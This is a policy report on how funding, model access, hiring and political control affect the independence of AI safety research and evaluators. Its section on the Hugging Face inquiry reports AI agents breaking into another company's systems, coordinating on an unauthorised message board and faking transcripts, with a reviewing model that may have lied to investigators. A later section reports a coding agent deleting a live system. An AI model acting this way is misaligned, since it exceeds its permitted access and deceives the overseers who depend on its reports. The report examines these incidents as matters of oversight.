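The same method could work for AI developers' records of conversations with users. A developer could have good privacy reasons for not publishing the logs and still let a team chosen by someone else analyse them. A study of chatbots and lonely teenagers, for example, would need this kind of access.

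HEI's two main funders want different things, an advantage that would be hard to copy. The EPA may be embarrassed if pollution turns out to be less harmful than it claimed, and carmakers may face stricter rules if it is worse, so each has a reason to watch for bias towards the other. The British government regulates frontier AI very little and wants developers to invest in Britain, so on some questions it might be as pleased as OpenAI to hear that a model is safe. An AI fund modelled on HEI would probably need a third group of funders with no stake in the industry's growth.

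### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors, to develop better ways of manufacturing chips and share the results. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent staff to a shared plant in Austin, Texas.

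Such a consortium could raise its members' total research spending by committing them to work they would otherwise avoid because rivals would benefit. It could also lower their spending by sparing them from repeating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers before and after the consortium began. They estimated that it led members to cut their research spending by about 9 per cent, or around $300 million.

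Irwin and Klenow took the lower spending as evidence of less duplication, so the members may have learned as much as before for less money. But the estimate can't rule out that members did less research. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their later spending.

If sharing saved the members money, they had good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, and the government's subsidy may have produced no extra research. Federal funding ended in 1996, and the members carried on without it.

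Sharing research on jailbreaks might save AI developers money in the same way, so governments should be slow to subsidise it. Public funding makes more sense for research that developers wouldn't pay for even as a group. A joint AI fund may also be useful even if it doesn't raise total spending.

### The five designs compared

HEI and SEMATECH had no AI models to share, so the access column gives the nearest equivalent.

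| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Who owns the results | Access to models | If a funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | AISI's sponsors, then an independent panel and board; funders may also score | Grantees, with a free licence to the project | Computing and model credits | Fewer grants, but losing AISI would probably end it |
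| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropies | The developers' industry body, since 2025 | Unclear | Up to each developer | Smaller fund unless others give more |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Government in cash, developers mainly in credits | The laboratory, with scientific advisers | Not yet announced | Credits and special access | Loses that company's models too |
| HEI | EPA and motor industry, about half each | Independent scientists | HEI publishes the reports | Confidential health data, through HEI | Loses half its core budget if the EPA goes |
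| SEMATECH | Chipmakers and, until 1996, the Defense Department | Mostly the members | Shared among members | Joint plant and borrowed staff | Members continued without federal money |

HEI offers the best protection against interference by funders, and the Biosecurity Lab offers the best access to models. An AI safety fund needs both. It could copy HEI's separate committees and still accept credits and access from developers, as long as the developers had no vote on the projects. The Alignment Project is already close to this. It would mainly have to stop funders from scoring applications and have outsiders check a sample of the applications rejected at the first stage.

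### Gifts, levies and fees

All the company money in the three AI programmes is voluntary. Gifts can be arranged quickly because Parliament doesn't have to pass a law, and OpenAI was able to enlarge the Alignment Project while the project's first round was still under way. A willing donor may also lend engineers or give access to a new model. But the donor decides how much to give and when to stop, and its competitors are free to give nothing.

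A levy would make all the large developers pay. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025. Betting companies used to choose how much to donate for research, prevention and treatment. They now have to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of business. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body that also backs the Alignment Project.

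AI developers could afford something similar. Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA. The whole Alignment Project, at about $36 million, equals 0.3 per cent of that. A 0.1 per cent charge on this one company would raise about £9 million a year, well over OpenAI's single gift. A British levy would probably have to apply to sales in Britain, which would raise much less, so a levy would work better if several countries adopted it together.

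Developers could respond to the levy by cutting their voluntary grants, and some would see no need to do more than pay it. A levy based on sales would also shrink if the industry had a bad year, just when companies might be cutting their own safety teams. And it would give ministers new money to direct towards whatever worried them that year. They could reduce that risk by passing the money to a body like HEI, where scientists choose the projects.

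A user fee is narrower than a levy, because a company pays it for a particular service. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration a fee when they apply to have a new medicine approved. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster. They have also given the industry some influence, because Congress has to renew the system every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance targets with the companies.

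Fees could pay for the tests that AISI runs before a model's release, but only if testing were compulsory. While it is voluntary, charging for it would give developers another reason to refuse. Fees also can't pay for most of what the Alignment Project does. Research such as developing a new theory of how models learn isn't part of reviewing anyone's application, so there is no applicant to charge.

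A levy on the largest developers is the better source of money for that research, and voluntary agreements remain useful for access to models. Governments should keep the levy separate from these agreements, because developers set the price of their own model credits. If they could pay the levy in credits, a £10 million obligation might cost them a fraction of that.

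## How company money, access and jobs influence safety research

A levy would stop developers from deciding how much to give, but evaluators would still need unreleased models, which only the developers have. Many evaluators have also worked for a developer or might want to. A company can therefore influence research without asking anyone to change a result, by funding some topics and ignoring others, limiting what researchers may publish, refusing them access next time, or hiring them. Researchers may also hold back to avoid annoying a company that might one day fund or employ them.

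This self-restraint is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because a study that nobody dared to propose leaves no record, whereas a paragraph that a company deletes remains in an earlier draft.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where companies and public bodies have paid for large numbers of similar trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence non-profit Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies with and without company sponsors. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked (plausible range 19 to 37 per cent) and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would.

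The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, such as whether patients had an equal chance of getting each treatment, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the difference in results between the two groups probably comes from choices that the standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Some may not reflect bias, because companies tend to drop poor drugs before paying for a large trial.

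An AI evaluator faces similar choices. A company that paid for a test of its safeguards could ask for attacks in English only, and every number in the report would still be accurate. The 27 per cent figure may not apply to AI safety research, because a drug trial tests one product, while much alignment research produces a method or a theorem that makes no company look better or worse. The drug evidence therefore applies best to evaluations of named models.

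### Money and the choice of topic

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements, so it finds direct grants but misses funding that authors don't disclose. The share of papers with company funding rose from less than 2 per cent in 2015 to about 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

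Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2 per cent of those with no acknowledged funding. Company-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than they cited other work, and cited newer research.

Researchers who want citations therefore have a reason to work on what companies fund. But citation counts don't measure whether a paper's findings are biased. Companies may pick the best researchers, or pay for computing power that makes better papers possible. The data also cover AI research in general and stop just as ChatGPT appeared, before most of today's safety programmes existed.

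In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked safety and ethics researchers why their field rarely studies the people who use AI. They surveyed 93, mostly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of people produce valuable evidence, though those with technical backgrounds tended to value such studies less. The main obstacles were time, money and finding participants, and many researchers also described tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors.

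About 71 per cent of those surveyed worked in universities, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. People who volunteered for an interview were probably more interested in human studies than their colleagues. The research wasn't about company influence, so it gives no estimate of how many people avoid a topic to please a developer.

Company support could change what a field studies without anyone intending it. Running an automated test takes model credits, which developers often give away. Recruiting 500 teenagers for a study of loneliness takes cash, staff and ethical approval. If a university group has plenty of credits and little cash, it will probably run more automated tests and recruit fewer teenagers, even if its funder has no preference.

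### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used this funding to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, influence which questions individual scientists studied, and find academics who would be useful to them.

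Tobacco research is a worrying precedent. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Thirty-seven per cent concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, and about three-quarters of those had authors with links to the tobacco industry.

The evidence on AI research mostly documents financial ties to companies, without comparing the conclusions of researchers who have them with those of researchers who do not. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Making the comparison would mean sorting those papers by their conclusions and checking whether authors with ties were more favourable to the industry.

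Defenders of company funding can also reply that AI companies behave differently from tobacco companies. Cigarette makers paid for research to cast doubt on a danger they knew about, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warn the public about their own products. AI also has many safe uses, unlike cigarettes, which have none. Universities that refused all company support would have trouble studying the most capable models.

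These are good reasons not to expect AI companies to deny every danger. They don't refute Abdalla and Abdalla's argument, though, because a company can steer research whether or not its product is as harmful as cigarettes. A developer that sincerely worries about catastrophe may still fund little research on how its chatbot is affecting teenagers now.

### Access and confidentiality

Academics can test a released model without an agreement with its developer, but doing so may break the terms of service. Kang, Pentland and colleagues (2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models for dangerous behaviour or published the results. Companies wrote these terms to prevent misuse, but a researcher's attempts to jailbreak a model look much like a criminal's. Kang and colleagues asked developers to promise to protect researchers acting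 in good faith. They considered the companies' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of corporate incentives.

Evaluators need the developer's permission to study unreleased models, and that permission comes with conditions. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Such terms are normal in business, but to judge a model's risk, readers may need facts that the company regards as trade secrets, such as how it trained the model.

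Confidentiality also affects public programmes. According to the Bloomberg columnist in Mint, AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements but talk privately about their worries over new AI systems. It is unclear whether the agreements protect the companies' secrets, the government's or both, or how long they last.

AISI's published jailbreak results can't have pleased the companies, but they don't show whose safeguards were weakest. There is a strong case for keeping a flaw secret until the company fixes it, and a much weaker one afterwards. If an agreement allowed AISI to name the company and describe the flaw six months after the repair, users would be almost as well protected and the public would learn far more.

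### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail, so readers can see what OpenAI controlled.

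OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The two sides then agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded several important subjects that a regulator would probably have started with: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

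The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers but couldn't run the main model, an internal prototype. The first visit was planned for two days, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI didn't have to give this extra access, which Wijk and colleagues say greatly improved their understanding.

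The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but in six days they used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on Sol to analyse it. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made their account too charitable, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. An evaluator without its own computing power may have to accept this sort of help even if it refuses money. One solution might be to run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers, which would keep the transcripts private without relying on a model that took part in the attack.

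OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that it had removed nothing important apart from the redactions they had marked. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that when drafting and editing, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Researchers rarely acknowledge that they had a company's future cooperation in mind as they wrote. They stood by their findings. Their caution may have been reasonable, since a harsher report could have been the last of its kind, but readers still got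 a version written partly with OpenAI's reaction in mind.

Many unwelcome findings still came out. The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had faked parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI admitted that it had been unaware of the breach for a week and that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company left out the exact prompt it had given the agents.

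OpenAI couldn't have kept this incident quiet, however, because Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. On 29 July, the day OpenAI and the investigators agreed the terms of the inquiry, Hugging Face also published its own technical account, with code and evidence from its systems. A failure inside a developer's own network, with no victim to report it, would be a much harder test of whether the company lets bad news out.

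### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for a time. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

As recently as 5 October, both companies were asking for strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to a competitor. Other proposals were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop them from working at two developers at once.

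Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

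Under its distinction, Anthropic gives the most freedom to evaluators it already knows. A new evaluator might be the most likely to question how Anthropic and its regular evaluators work, but it would need the company's approval for its first report.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture therefore has much more to lose than the evaluation fee if it upsets Anthropic. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter by evaluators calling for control over findings, broad access and protection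 from retaliation as minimum conditions for this work. The letter also opposes evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agrees that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its outside assessors, on different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) strongly criticises the arrangement. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but the company can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's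 parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors announced these restrictions themselves.

Goodfire will use its own software to monitor training, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. That sounds useful, but it makes Goodfire more like a supplier than an assessor, since it would be judging models it had helped to correct.

Uncertainty about what safety tests show also lets companies be selective about which results they question. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood thinks it is very difficult to make sure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test. A company can therefore object, often with some justification, that a test was unrealistic when it dislikes the result, and is unlikely to mention the problem otherwise.

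OpenAI chose its assessors only in November, so it is too early to say whether embedded evaluators will publish unwelcome findings. The most informative sign would be an evaluator disclosing a serious fault before the company did, and the company then inviting that evaluator back.

### Hiring, moving and firing

Around 2 September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside the US. He had advised the British prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, and was the main author of the government's AI action plan. He had left Downing Street about a year earlier. Anthropic said he would stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he resigned from ARIA within days, and that MPs asked how anyone had cleared the conflict of interest.

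Other British politicians have made similar moves. The Greek news site Dnews reported that Sunak advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and that George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told Dnews that a company gains a huge advantage when someone brings it inside knowledge of government AI policy. Clifford said that companies and governments would make the most important decisions about AI together, and that his job was to make Anthropic a real partner to countries that want control over the technology.

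Nothing in these reports suggests that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he worked for the government. The case also involved no safety finding, so it can't show whether Anthropic would suppress one. The worry is that if officials still in government see colleagues move to well-paid jobs at developers, some may avoid antagonising a possible employer, perhaps without noticing.

Movement in the other direction has benefits. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). People who have trained models know where to look for faults, so an institute that refused to hire them would miss more. But they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter. Those assumptions are harder to deal with than a financial interest, which people can sell before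 starting work.

Companies can also put pressure on their own staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says working closely with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its safety work.

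Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones. If so, the dismissals could hinder embedded evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Those evaluators depend on employees' help, and an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably keep quiet.

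### Donations that depend on share prices

Philanthropy gives AI safety researchers an alternative to company and government funding, but much of the money comes from AI wealth or soon will. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker. Coefficient's biggest donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

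Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. The couple no longer profit personally from the shares, but if the vehicle keeps them, the money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's share price.

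In the Hugging Face inquiry, this link would have given Redwood's funder an interest in a competitor of OpenAI, which was under investigation. Any resulting bias should have made the report harder on OpenAI, but the investigators were willing to soften its tone, which suggests the opposite pressure was stronger. A serious fault at Anthropic would better test whether the link biases Coefficient's grantees.

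Anthropic's listing has made these sums far larger. At the listing price, its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The same pledge was worth about $38 billion in early 2026, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given away, by the estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. If this money arrives at all, most of it will go to causes such as global health. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

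An alarming report from a small non-profit is unlikely to move the share price of a $1.5 trillion company, so the non-profit has little reason to fear that publishing one would shrink its own grant. The donors' opinions matter more, since employees who joined Anthropic because they believed in its approach will choose which safety groups to support. A group that improves Anthropic's methods may find it easier to raise money than one that wants the company to stop training new models, even if no donor threatens anyone.

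METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. According to Infobae, it announced in August that it had raised $71 million from other donors in six months, so a well-known organisation can afford this rule, though a new one might not. METR has also published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, including its view that models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But it still depends on developers for access and large amounts of free model use, which the rule doesn't cover.

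The same wealth also funds journalism. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on the Anthropic pledges. Disclosure lets readers make allowances, but the outlet still depends on the same funder. Donors could do more by selling their shares when they make a gift and giving the cash to a board they don't control. Grantees' budgets would no longer depend on the company's share price.

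### Safeguards

The disputes of 2026 were mainly about access and publication, so public funders should start with contracts that guarantee both, even though rules about money are the easiest to write. An evaluator should be able to publish by a fixed date, mark every redaction and list what the company refused to show it. A neutral expert could settle arguments over trade secrets, which would be better than letting the company judge its own claims.

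Fixed-term access would also help, because a company couldn't end it early over a critical report. The company could still decline to renew it, and access rules can't help an evaluator whose agreed questions leave out the main problem.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they join a company whose work they have overseen. These need more care, because AISI already pays less than the private sector, and a two-year ban on joining any developer would put off good candidates. A six-month ban covering only companies whose models the person had recently tested would put off fewer of them and still make it harder to trade a favourable report for a job.

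Blind pooling mixes several donors' gifts so that researchers don't know whose money paid for their project. It works best for grants and would do little for an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices, who knows which company might object to the findings.

| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind pooling of gifts | Loyalty to, or fear of, a particular donor | Researchers still know that the industry pays, and still need its models |
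| Independent selection of projects | Funders choosing topics or rejecting awkward proposals | Applicants may avoid awkward topics, and selectors may share the companies' outlook |
| Guaranteed publication | A company blocking or endlessly delaying a report | The company can narrow the questions, and authors can soften their tone |
| Contractual access | A company cutting off access during the work because of a bad result | The company can refuse to renew, or its government can intervene |
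| Cooling-off periods | Favours in return for a job soon afterwards | Hopes of a later job, and assumptions brought from an old one |
| Several funders | One donor threatening to close a programme by leaving | Donors may all owe their wealth to AI companies |

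## How political control influences government research

A publicly funded safety institute doesn't need grants from developers, but politicians decide who leads it, what it studies and how much it can spend, and they can stop it from publishing. The American institute experienced most of these forms of political control in 2025 and 2026, although several of the reports about it rely on anonymous officials.

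### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. The institute tested models before release with its British counterpart and published accounts of the tests. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No law defined the institute's job, so he could do this without Congress.

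According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mission is now to test American and foreign systems for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. The centre is also industry's main contact in government, and it represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. It therefore looks for faults in American companies' products while also defending those companies abroad.

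Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. The White House's motive is in doubt. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Some officials also blamed that dispute, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

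Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. The administration didn't say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so his departure is weak evidence of interference. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

The centre had little influence during Fall's three months. In June the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Fall's office seems to have tested the model days beforehand, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and did not list the centre as a participant.

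The name most recently changed to CAISSI, after Trump decided to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". An executive order directed agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

On 12 October CNA carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left.

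In November two unnamed former officials gave a similar account in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* and said the White House arrangement was informal. The two reports rely on different people, which makes the basic story more credible, but nobody in the government has confirmed it on the record.

### What the centre stopped publishing

People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said that Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security. They also said that White House officials had ordered the centre to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The removal was publicly visible, but the claim that the White House ordered it rests on these sources.

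The centre has published some research since the June order, so the Associated Press's November report that it had stopped is too broad. NIST has since listed assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. In July the centre and AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, titled *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

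The model assessments on NIST's list since the 2025 renaming all appear to concern Chinese models. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. The assessment didn't name the American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so readers couldn't tell which of them was the most dangerous.

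The administration may prefer results that make American companies look good, but there is also a practical explanation. The centre can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission, while American developers lend it unreleased models voluntarily and may want the results kept private. NIST's list isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A report naming an American model with a serious unfixed weakness in its safeguards would be strong evidence of independence, though publishing one before the repair might be irresponsible.

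Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had called for the centre to have more money and responsibility, so at least one developer didn't want it weakened. A company may prefer dealing with technical staff it already knows rather than security officials who could delay its next release.

### Closer to the President

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects to the administration treating model safety as a national security issue. He thinks this encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

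Others think working closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its record in the Commerce Department supports them, because distance from the White House didn't give it much say over Mythos. The British government promised AISI more money three months after moving it into the prime minister's office. It might have promised that money anyway because of the summer's security incidents, but the move clearly didn't hurt AISI.

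The government also published the warning that AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham in November, so an institute that works for a head of government can still warn the public. But the warning supported Burnham's own call for international action. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A CAISSI director who wrote a similar letter would be contradicting the President, knowing that a predecessor lasted four days in the job.

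The new Super Intelligence Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and its task is to keep America ahead. CAISSI's staff may find it easier to get their results to the President through the force, but the public would still see them only if the White House allowed it.

### Choosing what to study

Ministers can also influence research by changing an institute's remit, as British ministers did in February 2025 when they renamed AISI and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. AISI has no founding statute, so ministers could make the change without a vote in Parliament.

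The new name changed AISI's work less than it might suggest. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, and it has continued to study how AI persuades people. It did, however, stop focusing on bias, which left that subject mostly to universities. A small institute has to choose its subjects, and Britain has regulators for discrimination. But ministers can drop a subject they dislike as easily as one they have good reason to think others are covering.

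American universities would have trouble filling such gaps. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledged $5 billion is for using AI in science rather than studying the harm AI can do, and it comes from the budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Lawmakers also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, but he said he didn't know the details.

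None of these figures lists AI safety grants separately, so the cuts could have reduced such research a lot or hardly at all. A proposed rule might matter more than the totals, because it would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money. Kratsios argues that too few grants now go to groundbreaking ideas and says that NSF will continue to choose on merit. Thousands of scientists have criticised the rule.

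Scientific reviewers can be too cautious, and a fund could deal with that by reserving some money for unusual proposals. Letting political appointees choose which proposals to fund creates a worse problem for safety research. They could reject a study of AI agents escaping human control because the President thinks the danger is a hoax, and the applicants might never learn the reason.

### Governments watching their own AI

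Governments both buy and test AI. CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. A bad result could embarrass both the company selling the system and the officials who wanted it.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure it calls institutional compromise, in which an organisation deliberately installs an AI agent that then goes beyond what its operators intended. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper warns that people check a useful agent less over time and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over.

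Suppose a government department stopped properly supervising an AI agent that assesses benefit claims. Its managers would have to admit the failure, and ministers might have to admit that claimants had lost money. An institute that reports to the same ministers would find it hard to press for these admissions. A similar conflict of interest arises when a government wants a domestic company to lead the world in AI. If the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the leading American model was unsafe, the finding would strengthen the case of foreign regulators, whom the centre is partly meant to resist.

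Government testing can still be useful. Government staff may have access to classified information and systems that outsiders don't, and they often want their own department's equipment to work. But someone else should be able to check their conclusions.

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring network that is independent of developers and of any single country. It would use public evidence, including conversations users have shared, procurement records and signs that an AI system has copied itself to new computers. They consulted 14 experts but haven't tested the methods on a confirmed case of lost control. They acknowledge that much of the best evidence, such as companies' internal logs, isn't public. For a military system, even purchase records might be secret, so the network would add to government monitoring but couldn't replace it.

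### Founding an institute by law

A statute could make an institute harder to close or quietly redirect. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would set funding at $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, withdrew an amendment to raise this to $100 million, saying it wasn't yet possible to know the right amount.

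The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy has its own supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the centre there would create a different conflict.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass both houses. If it isn't law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump could veto a bill that limited his control of the centre. To override him with every member voting, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican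 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The unanimous committee vote suggests this isn't impossible.

The law would still leave the President a lot of power. He could replace the director, and American courts have limited how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal. Even if the law authorised funding, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

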